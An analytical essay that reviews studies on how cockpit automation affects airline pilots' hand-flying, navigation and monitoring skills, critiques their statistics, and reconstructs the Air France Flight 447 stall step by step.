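The explanation is plausible, but these correlations can't establish it. With only 16 pilots, we calculate that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.83 for navigation, and from 0.42 to 0.91 for the stall warnings. The theory is also about habits over years of flying, while the researchers sampled thoughts during one simulator visit. A pilot whose mind wanders in the navigation test may miss a descent he still knows how to fly, which would be a lapse of attention rather than a lost skill.

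A lapse of attention is a less likely explanation for the airspeed failure, because it is hard to daydream while the control column is shaking. The researchers did not ask about thoughts during the failures, so the correlation is with mind-wandering in the rest of the session. Tired or less motivated pilots might both daydream more and handle faults worse. A tired pilot should also fly worse by hand, but mind-wandering did not correlate with hand-flying errors. This is only weak evidence against tiredness or low motivation as the cause, because most pilots made few such errors.

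To settle the question, researchers would have to assign some pilots to follow the computer closely for months, leave others to their usual habits, and then test both groups without the computer. Casner's team called for research on active monitoring but was unsure whether people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

### How much hand control the pilots had kept

Casner's hand-flying results are less reassuring than the summary that scanning and hand control were "mostly intact." That partly explains why the summary seems to contradict simulator studies in which pilots with little recent practice flew less accurately. The rest of the disagreement comes largely from what each team measured.

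The 16 pilots flew by hand along the computer's stored route, once with the flight director and autothrottle and once on raw data. The researchers counted an error if the pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or if a course pointer reached the end of its scale. We added up their counts for each phase of flight.

| Phase | Errors with flight director | Errors on raw data |
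|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 16 of 144 | 13 of 144 |
| Approach | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 |
| Missed approach | 3 of 64 | 15 of 64 |

Most of the errors in the missed approach were errors of speed. Here the text of the paper contradicts the researchers' own table. They wrote that pilots were significantly more likely to make a speed error with the flight director than on raw data. According to their table, pilots made speed errors in 12 of 32 assignments on raw data and in only 2 of 32 with the flight director. The odds of an error (errors divided by successes) were therefore nine times higher on raw data:

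$$\frac{12/20}{2/30} = 9$$

The researchers reported this same odds ratio but attached it to the wrong condition. The table is almost certainly right, because they explained the difference by suggesting that a busy phase of flight had overwhelmed the pilots' scanning and control, which makes sense only if the pilots struggled on raw data. Their test statistic also matches one calculated from the raw counts as if all the assignments were independent, but each pilot flew several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p < 0.01.

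Pilots flying a missed approach on raw data failed to meet more than a third of their speed targets, an important exception to "mostly intact". In this maneuver the pilot adds thrust, raises the nose, changes the flaps and starts a climb within a short time. In Ebbatson's experiment, speed was also the measure most convincingly linked to recent practice.

The exception also narrows the gap between hand control and navigation. The pilots made errors in 27 of 160 opportunities (17%) in the navigation test. When hand flying on raw data, they made errors in 10% of opportunities overall and 23% in the missed approach. These percentages combine different tasks with different limits, so we can't use them to tell which skill had faded more. The navigation errors were often more dangerous, because a pilot who is too low in the wrong place can hit the ground. But the error rates don't support a sharp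 distinction between hand flying as a skill that lasts and navigation as one that fades.

Casner's limits were also far too coarse to detect the differences that other researchers found. In the 2014 study by Haslbeck's team, long-haul captains strayed clearly further from the localizer than short-haul first officers, but both groups' largest deviations averaged under one dot, which Casner's team would not have counted as an error. Even a pilot who strayed 1.2 dots, enough to fail a European licence check, could have had no errors recorded in Casner's study. Casner's sample was small too, with only 16 pilots. Two of them went off the glide slope on raw data, which by our calculation is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 38%.

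The teams also asked different questions. Casner's team wanted to know whether pilots who had once learned raw-data flying thoroughly could still do it without serious error, while Haslbeck and Hörmann wanted to know whether pilots with more recent practice fly more precisely. The answer to both can be yes, because a well-learned skill may decline to a level that is usually adequate, and pilots who practise may still fly more accurately. Casner's team themselves wrote of "rustiness" and recommended at least some additional raw-data practice. They thought hand flying with the flight director on probably does not maintain a pilot's instrument scan, which supports the reader who made the same objection at Air Facts.

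Casner's reassuring findings apply only to pilots who had already learned to fly well by hand. His team warned that the findings might not hold if airlines or flight schools cut back on early training in hand flying. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of operators.

### Students who relied on a tablet

In *Cognitive skill degradation*, her master's thesis at Iowa State University, Volz (2018) compared students who used automation for flight planning with students who did not. Casner did not make this kind of comparison among pilots.

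She first interviewed pilots about planning a flight. They thought calculation and estimation were the hardest skills for novices, and they mostly preferred to let a computer do the exact sums. But they still needed to estimate the answer, because novices tend to trust the output even when they have typed in the wrong number. In one of her test problems, pilots work out how long it takes to fly 524 nautical miles at 125 knots, which is about 4 hours 12 minutes. If a pilot accidentally enters 52.4 miles, the computer will return 25 minutes. A pilot who has roughly divided 500 by 125 in their head will know the answer should be about four hours.

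Volz then recruited 59 undergraduates with no experience of flight planning. She taught them to use an E6-B, a hand-held mechanical calculator for working out headings, speeds, times and fuel. Each student had to complete a practice test without errors before starting. They then answered six questions in each of five sessions, held two weeks apart. One group always used the E6-B, another alternated between it and a tablet version, and the third used the tablet only for the three middle sessions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with tablet sessions marked T.

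| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always by hand | 73 | 53 | 53 | 54 | 50 |
| Alternating | 75 | 90 T | 45 | 95 T | 47 |
| Mostly tablet | 78 | 95 T | 97 T | 97 T | 37 |

Between the first and last sessions, scores fell by about 40 percentage points among the students who had relied on the tablet and by about 20 among those who always worked by hand. This difference was just significant (p = 0.045), but the three groups' scores in the last session did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the tablet made the students less accurate.

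Oddly, even the students who always worked by hand declined, despite practising at every session. They lost almost all of their 20 points in the first two weeks and then stayed level. Volz deliberately gave them no feedback, so they may have repeated the same mistakes. They had also learned the method just before the first session, whereas Casner's pilots had trained for years before automation took over their navigation, so the two groups probably forgot in different ways.

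The clearest effect of relying on the tablet was greater effort in the last session. The mostly-tablet group took about 10 minutes, compared with just under 7 for those who always worked by hand, and rated their workload more than twice as high. A pilot who has to go back to mental arithmetic after a computer fails is usually short of both time and attention.

### Pilots who had stopped flying

The FAA has paid for research on how airline pilots lose cognitive skills. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (2024), Lubold, Finseth and colleagues at the aerospace company Honeywell tested 24 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 or Boeing 737. Eight met the legal requirement for recent experience, eight had last flown one of these aircraft six to 12 months earlier, and eight had been away for 12 to 24 months. Each pilot flew from Phoenix to Los Angeles in a simulator with the automation working, and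 the researchers stopped the flight at set points to ask what the pilot was thinking and doing.

The pilots who had been away still knew how an airliner performs and what a normal flight profile looks like. Those who had often flown from Phoenix or Los Angeles remembered the taxi routes. The pilots had more trouble with the automation. Those who had been away longest were more likely to select the wrong autopilot mode or forget how to engage the one they wanted. Four pilots knew that the computer could show their exact distance from the descent path but could not remember which page showed it. Lubold and colleagues concluded that collecting information, combining it and making estimates were more vulnerable to decline than predicting, planning and communicating.

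This study compared pilots by how long they had been away from flying, so it did not test what automation does to their skills. The pilots lost mainly the ability to operate the automation itself, which airline pilots in regular service use every day. Casner's pilots, by contrast, flew constantly but never navigated without the computer. Both findings fit the idea that pilots lose skill at the particular tasks they stop doing, even if they keep doing closely related ones.

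Many of the losses were small. On one request from air traffic control, pilots who had been absent took 5 to 8 seconds longer to act. Those absent longest made 64% less small talk with the other pilot than current pilots did. The researchers thought this might be a sign of strain, although the groups' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly. One pilot admitted having had "the comfort and confidence but not the performance". The pilots in Gillen's study, who had never stopped flying, were also confident.

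When the controller told the pilots to enter a holding pattern, 12 of the 24 programmed it into the computer incorrectly. Pilots who were flying regularly did no better than those who had been away, so time away can't explain the error. Lubold and colleagues suggested that initial proficiency may matter more. Holding was also the manoeuvre on which Gillen's pilots got their lowest grades, and they flew it without a computer.

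Each group had only four pilots per aircraft type. The researchers could not pool the flight data from the two types, and they relied heavily on classifying what the pilots said and did. Asking pilots to explain themselves partway through a flight may also have changed how they flew the rest of it.

Eleven of the absent pilots returned after another five months. Some took longer than before to find the fuel figures, and three of the five who agreed to a controller's request for a faster climb miscalculated the rate. But four of the six who had programmed the holding pattern wrongly the first time got it right, apparently because they remembered the earlier session. Any study that retests the same pilots will face this problem, because each test also gives them practice.

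## How attention to the instruments declines

Airline pilots watch the automation for most of every flight, so lack of practice can't explain poor monitoring the way it seems to explain inaccurate hand flying.

Suppose a crew intends to descend, but the autopilot is in a mode that will hold the aircraft level. The pilot monitoring may be inattentive and not look at the mode display, because a controller is talking or because the pilot is thinking about something else. The pilot may also read the name of the mode but not realize that the aircraft will stay level, which is mode confusion. Or the pilot may have forgotten roughly how high the aircraft should be at this distance from the airport, so that nothing on the panel looks wrong.

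Of inattention, confusion and forgetting, only forgetting is a loss of skill. An inattentive pilot may still know everything necessary, and a confused pilot may never have learned how the automation mode works. *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, a NASA slide presentation, also separates these problems. It lists the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 under lack of monitoring or understanding, not atrophied skill.

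### What a check is worth when faults are rare

A pilot who checks a reliable system almost always finds nothing wrong. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this affects the value of each check.

A pilot monitors 250 two-hour flights a year. Once in 500 flights, the automation makes an error without setting off an alarm. The error is visible for 60 seconds before it becomes dangerous, and each check during that minute has a 90% chance of catching it. A pilot who checks every 10 seconds makes 720 checks per flight, or about 360,000 in the two years between faults. The last column of the table shows how many extra checks it takes to catch one more fault, compared with the row above (or, in the first row, with never checking).

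| Time between checks | Checks between faults | Checks while the fault is visible | Chance of missing the fault | Additional checks per additional fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 67,000 |
| 20 seconds | 180,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10 seconds | 360,000 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 180 million |

In a 30-year career, this pilot would meet about 15 faults. Checking once a minute, the pilot would miss one or two of them. Checking every 20 seconds, the pilot would probably miss none, and so would never find out whether checking every 10 seconds was worth the trouble. The pilot therefore learns from experience to check less. If engineers halve the fault rate, each check is worth half as much.

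Rare faults also make pilots less likely to believe an odd reading. If the same pilot mistakes a normal reading for a fault on one check in 1,000, checking every 10 seconds produces about 360 false suspicions for every real fault. The pilot learns that when a reading looks wrong, they have usually misread it.

The table overstates how well frequent checking works, because it counts every check as an independent chance to catch the fault. A pilot deep in thought or conversation will miss several checks in a row, and if the lapse lasts a minute, it won't matter how often the pilot normally looks.

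### What pilots did with the time automation freed

Automation is supposed to free pilots to think ahead. Casner and Schooler (2014) tested this in *Thoughts in Flight* by asking pilots what they were thinking about.

Eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, half of them captains, flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a simulator. They had to cross one waypoint at 16,000 feet and a later one at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. The flight management computer steered the aircraft between waypoints, and the pilots could either let it plan the descent too or plan the descent themselves and give the autopilot one altitude and speed at a time. For example, a pilot planning a descent from 39,000 to 16,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute would work out that it takes 11.5 minutes. At 300 knots the aircraft covers about 58 nautical miles in that time, so the descent has to start that far before the waypoint.

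Every two minutes an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about and gave them the same three possible answers as in Casner's navigation test. Each pilot answered eight times, for a total of 144 answers.

| Situation when the experimenter asked | Answers | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot planned the descent | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
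| Computer planned the descent | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Pilot was about to miss a target | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Pilot was about to meet a target | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| A pilot was operating the automation | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Neither pilot was operating it | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

When the computer planned the descent, the pilots thought less about the task at hand and more about the rest of the flight. This is the benefit that automation's supporters promised. The pilots daydreamed more when the flight was going well and when they had nothing to operate, but not when the level of automation was higher.

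Casner and Schooler concluded that pilots may spend only some of their free time thinking about the flight. But the comparison between the two levels of automation suggests that the pilots spent nearly all of it that way. That comparison is weak, because only 24 answers came from pilots who were planning the descent themselves, and those pilots had chosen to. Some may have taken over because the descent was already going badly, which would also have kept their minds on the task. "Other thoughts about the flight" is also a broad category that included thinking about what to type into the computer next, so a pilot could give that answer without clearly knowing where the aircraft was.

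The researchers did not test the pilots' awareness because they feared this would reveal the purpose of the study. They thought pilots probably daydream more on real flights than in the study, because the study's pilots were flying a short, demanding arrival and knew someone was evaluating them.

### Boredom, interruptions and wandering thoughts

Daydreaming does no harm if the pilot still notices what matters, so Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, measured what pilots missed while monitoring a flight. Airlines made monitoring one pilot's job after a 1972 crash, in which an Eastern Air Lines crew was preoccupied with an indicator light that failed to come on and did not notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. The job includes calling out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude.

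The 16 pilots who had flown Casner's hand-flying and navigation tests each acted as pilot monitoring on two arrivals and one approach, while another pilot working with the researchers flew the aircraft. They missed 35 of 142 altitude calls, or 25%, and only one of them made every call.

In laboratory experiments, people who watch for a rare signal get worse at detecting it over time, and most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes. Some psychologists think sustained watching uses up mental resources. Others think people learn how rarely the signal comes and turn their attention to something more rewarding, as the pilot in the invented example might.

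Casner and Schooler found no significant decline between the first, second and third calls in each part of the flight. Pilots seldom spent more than a few minutes at a time just watching. They were at least as likely to report unrelated thoughts at the start as later on. The researchers suggested that experienced pilots already know how rarely they will need to pay attention. Each part of the flight lasted only about 16 minutes, so these results provide little evidence about boredom over hours of cruise.

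Interruptions had the clearest effect. Pilots made 82% of the calls when they were free to watch, but only 42% when they were talking or operating equipment as the call came due, missing 15 of 26. They would probably have missed about five of those 26 without interruptions, so interruptions seem to account for about 10 of the 35 calls missed overall.

The evidence on mind-wandering is harder to interpret. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 36% of their answers. On arrivals, where one altitude call follows another, they made 68% of the calls due just before they reported unrelated thoughts, and 91% of those due just before they reported thinking about the flight. On approaches, where pilots wait for a controller's next instruction, the pattern reversed, and they made 92% of the calls before reports of unrelated thoughts and 70% of those before reports of thinking about the flight.

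Casner and Schooler's explanation is that pilots save their daydreaming for gaps between calls, and that approaches have more gaps. On approaches, 32 of the 38 reports of unrelated thoughts came during a gap, compared with 29 of 75 on arrivals. This fits the data, but pilots' answers predicted missed calls only when they were given after the calls were due. What pilots reported thinking beforehand did not predict whether they would miss the next call. Casner and Schooler suspected that the question had reminded some pilots to make the call.

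They sorted the 35 missed calls by what was happening at the time:

- Nine coincided with an interruption only.
- Eight coincided with mind-wandering only.
- Six coincided with both.
- Twelve coincided with neither.

The pilots' minds wandered so often that some of these matches are probably coincidences. The list therefore gives an upper limit on the number of missed calls caused by distractions the researchers could observe.

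Monitoring may encourage daydreaming. At the highest level of automation, both pilots are mostly watching, yet pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 41% of their answers when they were the pilot monitoring and 21% when they were the pilot flying. Casner and Schooler suggested that the pilot monitoring feels less involved. However, the 41% comes from 41 of 101 answers, and their paper elsewhere gives 34 of 102 for what appears to be the same condition. That count would lower the figure to 33% and make the difference much less convincing.

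Altitude calls are also an imperfect measure of monitoring, because a pilot can watch the altimeter and say nothing. In a focus group that the engineering professor Nadine Sarter ran for the FAA, one participant said that an airline had prescribed the exact wording of these calls and then found that almost nobody used it. Some of the pilots who missed a call in the experiment may have known their altitude.

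### Looking at a mode without understanding it

*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reviews 20 studies, most of which used eye trackers. One is an experiment that Sarter published with Mumaw and Wickens in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation Mumaw gave while working at Boeing, describes the experiment's design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles, which took about an hour, and then took a test of how well they understood the automation.

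The mode display, a strip at the top of each pilot's main flight display, names the active modes. The pilots looked at it only about 2.5% of the time, and their glances at it averaged 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on the same screen. That is still enough time for a glance about every 16 seconds on average.

The researchers also tested whether pilots took in what they saw. Three times during the flight, they made the display show a mode that was wrong for that phase. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the mode, but only one pilot noticed that it was wrong, and only on one of the three occasions. The pilots who never looked were inattentive, while those who looked and noticed nothing either did not understand what the mode implied or did not think about it.

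The false modes did not change what the aircraft did, so a pilot who checked altitude and speed would have found both correct. Pilots might have noticed sooner if the aircraft had started to fly incorrectly. But altitude and speed can also look normal when a mode is about to cause trouble. In another part of the same flight, the pilots had to enter a new cruise altitude, and the computer then switched to a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point unless the pilot took an extra step. Until the planned point, altitude and speed would be correct, and only the mode display would show that the descent was not going to start.

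Other experiments also found that pilots neglect modes, though to different degrees. Björklund's team recorded 418 mode changes in 12 simulated flights from Amsterdam to London, and pilots never looked at the mode display after about 40% of them. When Diez's team stopped five Boeing 777 pilots at intervals and asked what they remembered, the pilots recalled altitude, speed and position well but often could not name the active modes. In a NASA experiment with ten crews, by contrast, the monitoring pilots looked at the modes about every four seconds. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since the NASA crews flew approaches with unusual events, when modes matter more.

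Eye tracking alone can't show how much a pilot understands. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that people can look at a display without understanding it, and can know about something they never looked at directly. Researchers therefore need to combine eye-tracking data with evidence from what pilots say and do.

Pilots may be confused about modes because they were never fully taught how the automation works. According to Mumaw, training for a new aircraft type covered only the basics and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. But it is hard to learn the system on ordinary flights, because there is no instructor and the system is so complex that its behaviour can look inconsistent. He thought pilots picked up a small set of procedures without a mental model they could use to predict what the system would do next. If he is right, much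 mode confusion comes from a lack of knowledge that pilots never had in the first place. The 2007 experiment suggested that the equipment was also part of the problem, because its state was hard to observe.

### Whether pilots forget what to look for

Knowing what to look for is a skill, because experienced people are better at it. In one of the studies Sarter reviewed, Brams and colleagues asked 30 airline pilots and 28 people with no flying experience to find malfunctions on an instrument panel. The pilots shifted their gaze between instruments more often, spent less time on each, and looked more at the relevant ones. In another of the studies, crews found a growing error in one pilot's airspeed display sooner if they spent more time checking it against the other pilot's.

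The closest thing to evidence that pilots lose their skill at scanning the instruments comes from Haslbeck and Zhang, who recorded the eye movements of 51 long-haul and short-haul pilots during a raw-data approach. Most long-haul pilots returned to the attitude indicator after each glance at another instrument. Short-haul pilots, who had more recent practice, used this pattern about as often as a triangular scan between instruments. Among the short-haul pilots, those who kept returning to the attitude indicator strayed further from the localizer.

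The long-haul pilots may have lost a better way of scanning, but they were also flying a different aircraft, and researchers did not record how they scanned earlier in their careers. The pilots were flying by hand, which is a different task from watching the autopilot to check that it is doing what the crew intended. Sarter writes that it is unclear whether the scanning patterns explain why long-haul pilots fly less accurately.

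Instructors in her focus groups described pilots who had learned only to follow the flight director and, without it, did not know what pitch and thrust would give them the performance they wanted. One participant said of this way of reading instruments that "it becomes a stare and not a scan". These pilots may never have learned to scan properly, rather than lost the skill. As with hand control, only repeated tests of the same pilots could show whether they forget.

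### Whether training improves monitoring

No study appears to have shown that training makes airline pilots better at supervising automation on ordinary flights. Sarter concluded in 2024 that researchers still do not know what effective scanning looks like for each pilot, for the crew as a whole, or in different phases of flight. Without that knowledge, it is hard to decide what to teach. The 12 airline pilots, instructors, designers and safety specialists in her focus groups said that most airlines do not routinely train pilots to scan, and that when airlines do, they concentrate on the pilot flying.

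Some airlines are exploring eye trackers that show an instructor where a trainee is looking. The trackers could reveal that a pilot never checks the modes, but not whether a pilot who checks them understands them.

Some experiments suggest that monitoring can improve. *Thoughts in Flight* cites an earlier study by Casner in which pilots seemed to lose awareness when they used navigation automation, but recovered it just by talking about where they were and where they were going. That study involved flying in good visibility, not airline operations. Casner and Schooler also mention an experiment in which intensive meditation training improved people's sustained attention, though they consider this less practical for airlines. They ask whether pilots could learn to daydream only at safe moments, but did not test it.

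*Mission Impossible?*, UC Santa Barbara's press release about the study, goes much further than the paper. It says people are unlikely to get better at watching computers work, however carefully employers select or train them. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible. Even if they are right, training might help pilots who miss a quarter of their calls to miss fewer.

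Requiring pilots to check more things is unlikely to be enough. Casner and Schooler's pilots were already formally required to monitor altitude, and they still daydreamed and missed callouts. Some of Sarter's participants said that too many compulsory callouts had made pilots tune them out. A few airlines have responded by requiring fewer callouts.

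## Air France 447, step by step

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled and fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The crash, which people often cite as proof that automation has made pilots forget how to fly, supports that claim only if its pilots once had the skill they lacked that night. If nobody had taught them to fly a jet by hand at 35,000 feet, the crash is evidence of a training gap instead.

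The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using recorders that searchers had raised from the seabed 23 months after the crash. The report gives times in UTC.

Three pilots shared the flight because the planned duty period of 12 hours 45 minutes was too long for two. Shortly after 2:00 the captain left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right seat, aged 32, was the pilot flying and stood in for him. The copilot in the left seat, aged 37, was the pilot monitoring and had more than five times as many flying hours on this type of aircraft as the other copilot.

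### Forty-six seconds to the stall warning

The A330 calculates its airspeed from the difference between the pressure of the air ramming into a forward-facing tube (a pitot probe) and the pressure of the undisturbed air outside. It has three heated probes. Near a band of storms, ice crystals probably collected in the tubes faster than the heaters could clear them. When a tube is blocked, the pressure inside it falls, and so does the displayed speed. The blockage usually clears by itself in a minute or two.

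At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the autothrottle followed. The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The pilot flying said "I have the controls".

The false speeds also changed how the aircraft responded to him. On an A330, computers turn the pilot's side-stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, the computers limit the nose angle, and the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the measured speeds disagreed, the computers switched to alternate law, which warns of a stall but does not prevent one. In roll, the stick now moved the surfaces directly instead of setting a rate of roll.

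A gust had tipped the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying corrected to the left, moving the stick almost from stop to stop, and also pulled it back. In ten seconds the nose rose from about 2.5°, its angle in cruise, to 11°.

The pilot flying may have had a reason to pull up a little. The computers correct the altitude reading for speed, so the blocked probes would have made the two main altitude readings drop by 300 to 350 feet without any descent. But correcting a 300-foot loss does not require raising the nose to 11°. When the investigators simulated the flight without his inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually and its pitch and altitude barely changed. The turbulence was light, and his inputs caused the climb.

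Climbing uses up speed. If thrust only balances drag, an aircraft that climbs a height $h$ slows from $v_1$ to

$$v_2 = \sqrt{v_1^2 - 2gh}$$

An A330 cruises at about 460 knots (237 metres a second) relative to the air. By our calculation, climbing 3,000 feet (914 metres) would slow it to about 380 knots (196 metres a second). The cockpit displays show much lower speeds at that height because the air is thin, but those speeds fall in the same way.

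At 2:10:16 the pilot monitoring said "we've lost the speeds". He read out some of the failure messages in no particular order, then noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose to a little above 6°, but the aircraft kept climbing, and by 2:10:36 it had lost about 50 knots. At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying pushed the thrust levers to their takeoff setting and raised the nose again.

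About fifteen seconds later, all three displayed airspeeds were correct again, at 185 knots, so the fault that had started the emergency was over. The aircraft was near the top of its climb, at about 38,000 feet, and the flight would last more than three more minutes.

### A stall with the nose up

A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. A larger angle gives more lift up to a limit, beyond which the air stops following the upper surface of the wing and lift falls. This is a stall, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose to reduce the angle. A slower aircraft needs a larger angle to stay up, so a pilot who climbs until the aircraft is slow and then keeps pulling the nose up will stall.

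In cruise at Mach 0.8, an A330 flies only about 1.5° below the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning, a margin of roughly 40 knots. Two seconds after the continuous warning began, the aircraft started to vibrate, probably because air was separating from the wings. Later Airbus test flights in similar conditions suggest that within another four seconds the shaking was strong enough to deter a pilot from pulling back further on the stick.

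The pilot flying kept pulling back on his sidestick, and in response the computers moved the horizontal tail from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute. It stayed there until the end of the flight. When the captain returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42, the angle of attack was above 40° and the aircraft was falling through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up.

In the last recorded values, the aircraft's nose pointed 16° above the horizon, but the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots, and moving forward over the ground at 107 knots. If we ignore the wind, it was travelling downwards at about 45°, and the air was meeting it from about 60° below the direction of its nose. To a pilot judging by the nose, the aircraft would have seemed to be climbing. The altimeter showed that it was descending, and at 2:13:32 the pilot flying remarked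 that they were about to reach 10,000 feet. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

### A warning that stopped as the stall got worse

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and stopped just after the captain returned. By then the aircraft was far more deeply stalled than when the warning started.

The stall warning depends on angle-of-attack sensors, which need a good flow of air. The designers made the computers ignore these sensors when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, mainly to prevent false alarms. But a pitot probe faces forward, so when air comes from steeply below, it registers far less than the true speed. At angles of attack above 40°, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the computers ignored the angle readings, and the warning stopped.

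At about 2:12:17 the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid, and the stall warning sounded again. A pilot who used the warning to judge whether he was making things better or worse would have learned to pull up. The captain had even less information. He had not seen the climb, and within twenty seconds of his return the pilot flying told him "I have no more displays" and the pilot monitoring said "we have no valid indications".

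This is a weaker explanation for the nose-up inputs than it seems. After 2:11:45 the stall warning came back ten times, and the BEA found that only two of those returns coincided with a nose-up input. The pilot flying had also raised the nose for much of the 54 seconds in which the warning worked as intended.

The stall warning had been unreliable earlier, too. It sounded twice just after the autopilot disconnected, for 0.9 and 0.4 seconds. The angle of attack that triggers it depends on the aircraft's Mach number. With all three probes iced, the measured Mach number was probably far too low, which raised the threshold to about 10°. With correct readings, the warning would have continued for another two seconds and then sounded again for two more. The two short warnings the crew heard were easy to mistake for another false signal.

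Investigators compared accounts from 17 similar events and found that pilots noticed the stall warning, but many tended to think it was inconsistent with everything else. The investigators also cited experiments in which people under a heavy workload failed to take in rare alarms, particularly when the alarms conflicted with what they could see. By contrast, 14 of the 16 pilots in Casner's simulator lowered the nose at their first stall warning.

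### What the flight director displayed

The flight director's bars disappeared when the speed readings became inconsistent, then came back by themselves. They return whenever at least two of the three sets of air data agree for about a second, unless a pilot has switched the flight director off, which neither pilot did. After returning, the bars aimed at the cruise altitude only briefly. The system then went into a mode that holds a rate of climb or descent, apparently the rate the aircraft had at that moment.

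| Time | Vertical target of the bars | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Hold the cruise altitude | Autopilot disconnects, first nose-up input |
| 2:10:08 to 2:10:17 | No bars | Nose rising |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Return to the cruise altitude | Pilot monitoring reads out messages |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute | Pilot monitoring asks for a descent |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | Stall warning from 2:10:51, then the fall |

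For 49 of the 54 seconds of continuous stall warning, the flight director bars were indicating a climb. Once the aircraft began to fall, a pilot could have centred the bars only by raising the nose. Airline pilots follow these bars on almost every flight, and instructors in Sarter's focus groups described trainees who knew no other way to choose a nose angle.

The flight director bars cannot have started the climb, because they were missing for much of the pilot's first nose-up input. Around the time they indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, he was lowering the nose because his colleague had asked him to. They could have misled him only after 2:10:47, but nobody can be sure they did, because he never mentioned them and no camera recorded where he looked.

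Another display may also have led him to pull up. An arrow beside the speed scale shows the speed predicted ten seconds ahead. As the probes cleared and the displayed speed jumped back up, the arrow probably showed a strong acceleration, around when the stall warning began. Pilots learn to fear flying too fast as much as stalling, although the A330's drag rises so steeply with speed that dangerous speeds are hard to reach. A pilot who believed the arrow might pull up to slow down. But a pilot trying to slow down would be unlikely to select takeoff thrust at the same time, as this pilot did.

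### Other crews with the same fault

The investigators asked whether another crew would have done the same. They found a partial answer in 13 earlier flights on which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected by itself every time. None of the crews carried out Airbus's immediate actions for unreliable airspeed, which pilots must know by heart, or tried to set the recommended nose angle of 5°. None switched off the flight director, and four did not recognize the problem as unreliable airspeed.

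Even so, all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Altitude varied by about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings. On one flight the false readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds without a break, compared with 29 seconds on the left display of Flight 447. Crews usually held the cruise attitude or descended slightly.

A fourteenth case came closer to the accident. In November 2003, two pilots of the Brazilian airline TAM both pulled up when the autopilot of their A330 disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose by 8°. Each time the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard. Over four minutes, the load on the occupants ranged from nearly twice their normal weight to slightly below zero, but the altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

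Airlines supplied data for only some of the known events, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often crews get into difficulty. They do show that crews normally neglected the procedure. Flight 447 differed from the others in that it climbed 3,000 feet and a pilot responded to the stall warning by pulling back on the stick.

Part of the difference may come from how this crew was organized. Air France gave the captain, or his stand-in, the job of calling for an emergency manoeuvre, whereas Airbus divided tasks only between the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. That night the stand-in was also the pilot flying, so he was already busy, and Air France had no course that prepared two copilots to manage without a captain. The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and said so, but took over only at 2:11:37, and the pilot flying took the controls back almost at once without announcing it.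 Later both moved their side-sticks at the same time.

### What the pilots had been taught

All three pilots had met false airspeed in an A330 simulator within the previous 15 months.

| | Captain | Copilot, left seat (monitoring) | Copilot, right seat (flying) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total flight hours | 10,988 | 6,547 | 2,936 |
| Hours on type | 1,747 | 4,479 | 807 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3 | 2 | 1 |
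| False airspeed, A330 simulator | March 2008 | December 2008 | February 2009 |
| False airspeed, earlier courses | A320, 1997, with a study of flight at 35,000 feet | None | None |
| Stalls or flight near a stall, airliner courses | A300, in level flight at 33,000 feet; A320 | A320, buffeting in alternate law | A320, buffeting in alternate law and a demonstration of the stall warning |

The A330 exercise had little in common with the emergency over the Atlantic. It took place just after takeoff, the aircraft stayed in normal law, and no alarm sounded. The pilots practised nose angles and thrust settings for a climb near the ground. Air France and Airbus thought that was the most critical case, and argued that nobody can rehearse a procedure for every phase of flight.

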